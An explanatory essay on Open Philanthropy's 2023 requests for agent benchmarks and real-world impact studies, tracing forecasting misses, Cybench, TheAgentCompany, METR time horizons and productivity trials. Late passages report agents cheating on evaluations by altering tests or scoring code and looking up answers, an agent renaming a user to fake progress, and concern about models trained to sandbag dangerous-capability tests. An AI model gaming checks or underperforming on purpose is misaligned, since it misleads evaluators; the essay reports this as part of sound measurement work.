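# Ajeya Cotra's case for Open Philanthropy's 2023 requests for proposals on AI agent benchmarks and the real-world impacts of language models

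## The two requests, and why question-and-answer tests were not enough

On 10 November 2023 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published two requests for proposals (RFPs), which invited people to apply for grants for particular kinds of work. Both concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. The benchmark request offered grants for new benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The impacts request offered grants for trials, surveys, forecasts and other studies of what LLMs do in the real world.

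The benchmark request was specifically about LLM agents. An agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. Open Philanthropy gave examples of how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot can write the first draft of a simple program, while a capable agent could also test it, debug it and search the web when stuck. A chatbot can try to advise someone on identity theft, while a capable agent could carry out the theft. In late 2023 agents were very new and had done little of consequence.

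Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research that might clarify the risks from AI, led the effort. She drafted most of the benchmark request, working with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz, and most of the impacts request, working with Juniewicz and Tom Davidson. Javier Prieto helped with ideas and looked into possible grants for both. The "we" in the requests therefore refers to a team, though the argument matches what Cotra published under her own name. Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) traces both requests to a single four-page project description from July and August 2023. She had shown it to 47 people working on AI risk to find out whether they thought measuring AI would do harm by speeding up its development.

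Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants under the benchmark request, which it closed on 26 July 2024, and about $2 million under the impacts request, which it closed on 3 May 2024. Part of the $2 million paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. The team had expected something like this imbalance. Open Philanthropy's *[Closed] Request for Proposals* on impacts steered anyone with a suitable idea towards the benchmark request, and warned that the team would probably turn down a larger share of proposals under the impacts request, which was broader.

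### The argument

The case starts from a disagreement about how capable AI agents would become. Some experts thought that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, and Open Philanthropy could cite a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers that took the possibility seriously. Others thought that anecdotes and narrow tests had made the technology look more capable than it was. Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, had claimed that a system trained only on language would "never approximate human intelligence". The slides for a webinar later that month, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023), mentioned that some people thought LLMs were a parlor trick.

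How strictly AI agents should be regulated depends on which side is right. If agents are about to outperform people across the board, they could do catastrophic harm, either because someone tells them to or because training has left them with drives that nobody intended. Safety and security rules strict enough for that risk would make little sense if the technology is about to level off. Existing tests could not distinguish between these two futures, so observers with different intuitions drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra therefore argued for funding tests that people on both sides would accept as informative. A high score should make sceptics much more open to the idea of rapid automation or catastrophe, and a low score should reassure people who expect catastrophe soon, at least for a while. Such tests could give everyone some warning and let policymakers work from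 a scientific consensus.

Warning of what? Open Philanthropy named three outcomes that the benchmarks should help people to foresee:

- agents that can replace or outperform people in professions making up a large share of the labour market;
- agents that could, if they aimed to, cause destruction on a large scale, for instance by stealing or destroying billions of dollars, killing thousands of people, or developing and spreading biological weapons;
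- agents that hugely speed up research and development, above all in AI itself, by automating the steps that used to hold it back.

AI research is especially important on that list because systems that can do it well could help develop further systems faster than society can adapt. The funder made this argument again in Coefficient Giving's 2025 request for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*.

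Disagreement about AI risk affects policy less directly than the drafters suggested. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study that brought AI sceptics and worriers together. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance called for the same response. Someone who thinks that way doesn't need to settle the forecast before acting. By 2025 Coefficient Giving was itself pointing to "if-then commitments", under which AI developers agree in advance to take particular precautions if their systems reach particular levels of ability. People with very different expectations can agree to these commitments, but they still need a reliable way to tell when a system has reached the specified level. This objection therefore weakens the case for consensus on forecasts but leaves the case for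 measurement roughly unchanged.

Cotra also argued that existing tests were inadequate. Most were question-and-answer benchmarks, made up of self-contained multiple-choice or free-response questions that a model answers without acting on anything. She had two complaints about them. First, models got good at them much faster than forecasters expected, which left little room for scores to rise further. Second, even a meaningful score was weak evidence of what a system could do in the world.

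### Scores that rose faster than forecast

The evidence on speed comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, an August 2023 blog post that Cotra drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper. It relies mainly on two tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from sources such as practice papers for university entrance. Random guessing scores about 25%. When the test came out in September 2020, most models scored near that, and the best, GPT-3, scored 44%. MATH consists of problems from contests for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and models must produce the answers themselves rather than choose from a list. When it came out in 2021, the best model scored about 7%. Its creators observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would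 need new algorithms as well as bigger models.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose student Dan Hendrycks was first author on both MMLU and MATH, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 57% on MMLU and just under 13% on MATH, but the results were 68% and 50%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. By the time of the blog post, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU, close to the 89.8% that would count as expert level in every subject.

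The MATH result needs careful interpretation because nearly all of the gain came from one paper. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and its paper came out a day before the deadline. Had the contest closed two days earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Cotra and Piper mention this in a footnote and call progress on MATH "lumpy".

Other details make the forecasters' misses a little less surprising. The Hypermind software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his range, although he was fairly sure the MATH result would have been outside his range anyway. MATH may also have been easier than its human scores of 40% to 90% suggested, because the computer science undergraduates who took it had one hour for twenty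 problems and had to calculate by hand.

The forecast was still badly wrong. The same forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH in 2025, which was high enough to surprise Steinhardt, and that score was reached three years early. He had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, for a forecast without the software limits. The 2022 result was at around the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

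The next year's results complicate the story further. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and later reported, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, though Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second time. So people could predict these scores tolerably well after learning from one large surprise.

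Forecasters did not get better at predicting what the models could do for people. Cotra and Piper also looked at a survey of machine learning experts that AI Impacts ran in mid-2022, after the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark. The experts thought milestones such as writing an essay for a high-school history class were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. By 2023 the worse forecasting failures were about practical tasks like these, though a reader in 2021 would probably have drawn a lesson about benchmarks.

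A test can be useful even when forecasts of its scores are wrong. Although the forecasters were wrong about MATH, the test measured a real jump in ability, and a participant in a later forecasting tournament cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. But a score that goes suddenly from 7% to 50% gives no early warning, so nobody has time to prepare.

Saturation is the more lasting problem. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them, as has happened with MMLU. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's models gained only a point and a half between 2024, when GPT-4o reached 88.7%, and 2025, when GPT-4.1 reached 90.2%. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, close enough that the differences could be noise. Around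 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Cotra was right that question-and-answer benchmarks saturate, but benchmarks for agents do too, so this is an argument for harder tests of any kind. In 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that some existing benchmarks relevant to catastrophic risk were at or close to saturation, citing LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark funded through the 2023 request. To justify spending $25 million on agents in particular, the team had to rely on the other complaint about question-and-answer tests.

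### Answering questions and pursuing goals

The published benchmark request rests mainly on that other complaint. The story of the failed forecasts comes from the blog post and Cotra's draft project description. In the final text, sudden leaps in scores appear mostly as a problem for people designing new benchmarks.

Its main criticism is that tests like MMLU and MATH measure how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions, but not how well an agent can pursue an open-ended objective. All three outcomes on Open Philanthropy's list require that second ability. A model that can explain every step of a fraud may still fail at the third step when carrying it out, just as someone who knows a lot of chemistry may be unable to run a laboratory. The webinar slides added that most scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe depend on the ability to pursue goals autonomously, and that evaluators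 had especially neglected this ability.

The drafters used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence that question-and-answer scores were failing to settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast both near-term indicators and the chance of disaster by 2100, and could earn money by persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert in a relevant field gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds over four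 months of discussion, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Yet the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, and Open Philanthropy highlighted their broad agreement on how fast benchmark scores would rise. If two people expect the same scores but disagree about the danger, scores that match their forecasts cannot show which of them is right.

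This is a good argument with a couple of weaknesses. Agreement was less complete than the summary suggests. Steinhardt found that the tournament's superforecasters expected noticeably less progress on MATH and MMLU by 2024 than its AI experts did. The superforecasters initially put only a 5% chance on MATH going above 55%, apparently because they had missed the Minerva paper. More recent forecasts also show a link between benchmark predictions and broader expectations about AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. Epoch AI also points out that people who doubt that benchmarks are a good proxy for human-level AI can predict rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, which was the position Open Philanthropy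 had in mind.

The other hole is that both camps could be wrong about the scores together, and learn something from the shock. They were wrong. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

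| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Cotra and Piper wrote in 2023 that many experts would soon be surprised yet again, and AI progress did surprise them. The same people overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

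The experts, who were also the more worried group, forecast AI more accurately, but the Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, for AI or any other threat. Knowing in 2022 who would forecast best would have told you almost nothing about whether to worry. This finding supports Open Philanthropy's complaint more strongly than anything the drafters had in 2023, but the accuracy scores pool all 38 questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons. Scores for the AI questions alone might give a different result.

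The drafters had only what they called preliminary evidence on whether tests of agents would do more to bring people to agreement. It came from the same 2023 study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff helped to find the worried participants. Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers spent eight weeks looking for the questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would most change their minds about an AI catastrophe by 2100. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to matter little to them. One of the questions that mattered most was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously,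 and the worriers would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one.

So the study supports the kind of test that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, though it suggests that such a test might narrow disagreement only slightly. The typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of catastrophe, and they expected the answer to the METR question to reduce that gap to about 21.5 points, or by about 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, and a clear finding of dangerous abilities could move the sceptics further.

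## Tests of agents on difficult real tasks

A few benchmarks for agents already existed in late 2023, but Cotra's team did not think they could settle the argument either. Some tested agents in text adventures or video games, and it is debatable what skill at a game implies about skill at a job. Most of the others tested small errands on the web, such as finding the café closest to a university library. Open Philanthropy worried that the next generation of agents might do all of these errands perfectly while people still disagreed about how close agents were to doing anything important.

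The entry rules followed from that worry. Applicants had to build a set of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective by acting on something outside itself, such as a virtual computer, the internet or people, and report how at least one agent did on them. In one of the drafters' examples, the agent has to produce a nice meal for four, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget with two hours to prepare. It would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human to help in the kitchen. Academics, non-profits, individuals and projects inside companies could all apply, for grants of about $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years.

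Open Philanthropy would not fund tests of a bare language model's replies, or projects that mainly aimed to build a better agent, though it accepted that grantees might improve agents a little while getting their baseline results. Although it was worried about catastrophe, it also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or have good values, because the drafters wanted to know how competently an agent does a task when it doesn't refuse. It would not fund tools for good causes either, such as translation into neglected languages.

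### The three priorities and their price

The drafters wanted benchmarks with construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale, which they called the "three Cs".

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. If you measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, for example, an unhappy person may give a cheerful answer to make a good impression. The drafters wanted to measure how much impact LLM agents would have on the real world in the near future. A set of tasks can't easily measure that, because impact also depends on prices, laws and whether anyone adopts the agents. The drafters favoured tasks that come up in a real profession or in doing real harm, with as little simulation as possible. They would consider a game only if the applicant made a compelling case for it.

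Their overall standard is that a high score should move sceptics and a low score should reassure the worried. To meet it, a test must prevent agents that lack the ability from scoring well and ensure that agents that have it don't score badly. A test can easily do one without the other. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D benchmark* records a grant of $863,143 for a test of AI research ability led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for doubting stories of explosive AI progress. Sceptics would find it harder to dismiss a high score on a test designed by a fellow sceptic.

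A benchmark has consequential tasks if a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do the hardest of them would have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. The drafters liked a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to tell an AI system to go and make a million dollars, but they asked only that at least one task take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. Anthropic planned similarly difficult tests of whether a model could gather resources and avoid shutdown, with tasks that would take a competent but not world-class expert two to eight hours.

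The last priority was a scale on which scores rise gradually as agents improve. Suppose, in a made-up example not from the request, that a task has 50 steps and a single failure ends it. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, it finishes with probability *p*^50. At 95% reliability per step it finishes 8% of its attempts, and at 99% it finishes 61%. A benchmark that measured only the finishing rate would show a leap like the one on MATH, although reliability per step rose by only four percentage points.

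If the agent gets credit for the steps it completes before its first failure, its average score is *p*(1 − *p*^50) / (50(1 − *p*)), which still more than doubles, from 35% to 78%. But with partial credit the early score is well above zero, so people can see the agent improving before it can finish the job.

Partial credit helps but doesn't solve the problem, and the drafters said they were unsure how to solve it. Several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and they could not rule out a similar jump here. They suggested asking experts to rate how close an agent had come, counting how often a human had to step in, or starting the agent with part of the work already done. They also liked tasks with no obvious maximum score, such as making a piece of software run better.

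To get these three properties, they would give up much of what makes a benchmark convenient. A single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, and human judges could score it. An agent's results could vary between runs, perhaps because it had dealt with different people. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, whereas WebArena, an existing web benchmark, had 812.

### Two benchmarks that the request paid for

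Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $2,937,000, close to the top of its range, for a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang to benchmark agents' cybersecurity skills. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support and takes 40 tasks from four professional-level security competitions, in which teams find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems to obtain a hidden piece of text. It measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team in the competition needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

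Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without help. No model solved a task without help if the fastest team had taken more than 11 minutes on it. Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into a chain of questions leading up to the answer, so that a model could earn partial credit. On this measure OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 46.8%, though it solved only 10% of the tasks without help. Partial credit separated models that were bunched near the bottom, as the drafters had hoped, but it also changed which model ranked first.

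The low scores were also less reassuring than they looked, because in the main test each agent had one attempt and at most 15 actions per task, and could see only its last three exchanges with the computer. With three attempts and a better way of using the terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20%. With the chain of questions to guide it as well, it solved 27.5%, including a task that had taken the fastest team just over two hours.

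Scores then rose sharply. In her review of her forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks in a benchmark, almost certainly Cybench, and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. This 82% score came about fifteen months after the first results.

Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web based tasks* records a smaller grant of $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig, which paid for a benchmark set in an imaginary software company. For this benchmark, *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, administration and other office work. They used a US government database to choose occupations that employ many people at good salaries, and left out those that need physical labour. The agent works with a browser, a terminal and the company's internal websites, and can message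 simulated colleagues run by a language model.

Each task has several checkpoints worth points. An agent's score on a task is half the percentage of points it earns, plus 50 percentage points if it passes every checkpoint. This rule rewards finishing, but makes scores rise somewhat less smoothly. The score of the imaginary agent with 50 steps, earning equal points for each, would go from 21% to 69% under this rule.

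In a 2025 revision of the paper, the best agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The best result with an earlier version of the same agent software was 24%. These figures are now old. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. One agent could not get past a welcome message because it failed to click the "x" that closed it. Another could not find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it changed a different user's name to that colleague's.

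Xu and colleagues did not measure how well human professionals do on the tasks, and they warned readers not to conclude from the results that any whole job was about to disappear. They also said their tasks were on the easy side because programs had to be able to check the answers. The drafters had expected this trade-off between difficulty and automatic scoring but preferred difficulty, and Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for human judges and a handful of very hard tasks. Cybench and TheAgentCompany both have dozens of tasks and score them mostly or entirely by program. Automatic scoring has the advantage of making a benchmark easy for others to use. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release.

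In its 2025 request on capability evaluations, the funder, Coefficient Giving, argued that existing tests covered only some of the possible catastrophes and were often too easy. Cybench, for example, measured a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but not the ability to find the most valuable unknown security flaws. The funder wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a system could do serious harm. It said the hardest tasks should challenge world-class experts for days, which is much harder than a few hours' work for a typical expert.

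Open Philanthropy saw other gaps in testing besides the need for harder tasks. Evaluators could describe what a current model did but struggled to predict what the next one would do, or how much the same model would improve with better tools and prompting. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how to detect a model that had been trained to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, since its low score would be falsely reassuring. Outside evaluators also needed better access to the companies' models.

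### How much warning the tests gave

METR, which Cotra has since joined, made the best-known attempt to put agents on a continuous scale. The benchmark request had already pointed applicants to METR's tasks as a model, and disclosed that Cotra was married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human, then fits a curve for each agent relating that time to the agent's chance of success. In its simplest form, the curve is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time and *k* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The parameter *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish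 much faster than people. The people timed are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and most of the tasks involve software.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons took a little over six months to double. The drafters had wanted a trend like this because people can extrapolate it. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. An agent can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

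On 14 January 2026, Cotra used the trend to make a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. She had some reason to be cautious, because for 2025 she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast, while badly underestimating the AI companies' revenue. By March she thought the new forecast was far too low. She explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a human more than 8 hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if it could be measured at all.

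METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In January, Cotra had forecast a level above that limit. She doubted whether "time horizon" would mean much for longer projects, because a team can often split a month's work into pieces that take a few days each. If agents can do the same, one that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size.

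This was still a kind of warning. Cotra had put a 10% chance on AI research being fully automated by the end of 2026, and other forecasters had told her that this seemed high. After the Opus 4.6 result, she thought 10% was about right and could no longer find a solid trend that would rule it out. But she was already worried, so her reaction doesn't show that the evidence would persuade a sceptic.

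METR has since built longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say, in the rest of the title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a gap between work that a program can check and work that requires judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. An agent that does well on checkable tasks may therefore still lack something that AI research needs, and sceptics and worriers disagree on points like this.

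The Remote Labor Index is closer to what the drafters had asked for. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly due to better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

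That is a very fast rise, but anyone following the index could see it happening, unlike the overnight jump on MATH. A score of 41% on paid projects is also hard to square with the view that LLMs are a parlor trick. The two-way standard also required a low score to reassure worried experts, and the index did worse on that half. An expert who relaxed at 2.5% would have had good reason to worry again within about a year, though the drafters had asked only that a low score reassure people "for the time being".

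High scores can also be misleading, because agents can cheat. NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples in late 2025. METR had seen models alter the tests or scoring code meant to check their work. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up the answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

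A test that resembles real work has to let the agent run code and use the internet, but that freedom also lets the agent find ways around the task. Evaluators who want construct validity therefore have to check how agents got their scores. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones, which is one reason its evaluations take at least a week or two. Careful evaluators can manage cheating this way, but it is a much worse problem for people who rely only on leaderboard scores.

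Cotra came to expect less of benchmarks. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, published in February 2026, she ranked the kinds of evidence about AI's abilities that companies could disclose and put benchmark results last, calling them the easiest to get and the least informative. She still wanted companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, because a company might use a dangerous model privately long before releasing it. But she did not think benchmarks alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm. Each generation of tests saturates and a harder one replaces it, and she was not confident that even perfect scores on the current set would mean an AI could threaten the world.

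This is some way from the 2023 hope that a high enough score would make sceptics take catastrophe seriously. Cotra said it is hard to find an indicator that comes early enough for people to act on and is realistic enough that the other side can't dismiss it. She thought the ultimate measure was whether AI companies were seeing their own research speed up, a signal she called very clear but also very late.

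## Trials, surveys and expert forecasts

Cotra's team hoped the impacts request would reveal AI's effects on real work before they became obvious. Applicants could propose almost any study that wasn't a benchmark, and Open Philanthropy described eight kinds it would like to see.

Randomised trials headed the list. In these trials, researchers choose at random who may use an AI tool, or for which tasks, and compare the results. Without random assignment, a study may only show that keen users differ from everyone else. Open Philanthropy gave two examples. GitHub had found that programmers with its Copilot assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour instead of two, and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School had found that consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but others worse. A trial gives a believable estimate for the people, tasks and tools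 it tested, but the estimate may not apply to other work or to next year's model.

Polls with random sampling could show how many people use LLMs and for what. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had seen only informal surveys. Polls are less reliable for measuring how much LLMs help, because users have to guess how they would have done without them. Interviews with people who build, install or invest in agents can explain why a deployment works or fails, but many of those people have a financial interest in agents. Open Philanthropy also suggested collecting thousands of cases of LLM use in real jobs, for example from Reddit. These cases can show that a use is possible and reveal patterns in the failures, but they can't show how common those uses or failures are.

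Economic indicators are harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy wanted someone to track AI revenue, user numbers, company valuations and data-centre construction, and broader figures such as real interest rates. These rates should rise if investors expect a boom, since people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. But they also move for many other reasons, and at best they show what investors believe. Revenue is stronger evidence, though it appears only after a product works well enough to sell.

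### Tying scores to consequences

The request also asked for expert forecasts. The drafters were especially interested in conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen in the world if a benchmark reaches a given score. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people had agreed about future scores but disagreed about the danger, a difference that forecasts of scores alone don't show.

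Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel she was on at DealBook, a conference in New York. About seven of the ten people on it thought that AI able to do everything humans can do would probably exist by 2030, and eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker idea of what such an AI would be. Asking them for a conditional forecast would have made them say what they expected to happen if AI could do everything humans can do.

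The arithmetic also imposes some discipline. If *C* is a catastrophe and *S* is a given test result, then

P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* if *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*C* if not *S*).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming event at 20%. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two estimates must average to the original 1%, so anyone who would be alarmed by a high benchmark score should be at least slightly reassured by a low one.

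Conditional forecasts are hard to check, though, because nobody can score one if the condition is never met, and the consequence may take decades to arrive. A forecaster can also decide, after seeing the results, that the benchmark was too easy.

Researchers showed far less interest in the impacts request than in the benchmark request. Cotra thought this was because it is harder to think of good ways to measure AI outside benchmarks, even though everyone agrees that benchmarks tend to overstate how well AI will do in the real world.

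### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known trial of the kind the request described. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report on 16 programmers who worked on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. The researchers thank Cotra for feedback but don't name the request, or any other source, as a funder.

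Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, which let METR get a usable result from only 16 people, who completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra later mistakenly described the trial as splitting developers into two groups.

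The measure was the percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts, who predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. METR found that AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average was 34% higher with AI, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, and METR adjusted for that.

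After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to doubt polls about AI's effect on productivity, since even people who had just done the work mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to newer projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

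The warning about later models was justified. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that its figures underestimated the speedup.

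The study ran into trouble because many developers didn't want to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also ran agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

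A method that worked in early 2025 had become unreliable within a year, and it missed the people who gained most from AI. METR considered paying more for shorter trials, setting fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit keen AI users.

Other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that on standard economic assumptions this meant coding agents had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher got done. Others at METR disagree. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that.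 In that trial, developers who could use AI produced 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task, but took longer to finish.

### The expert panel

The impacts request helped pay for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They answer a survey every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions they give low, middle and high estimates, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Narayanan, the sceptic whose benchmark Open Philanthropy funded, co-wrote the paper.

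The median expert in the first three surveys expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and use 7% of the country's electricity. The public expected less on most questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Different kinds of expert gave nearly the same forecasts.

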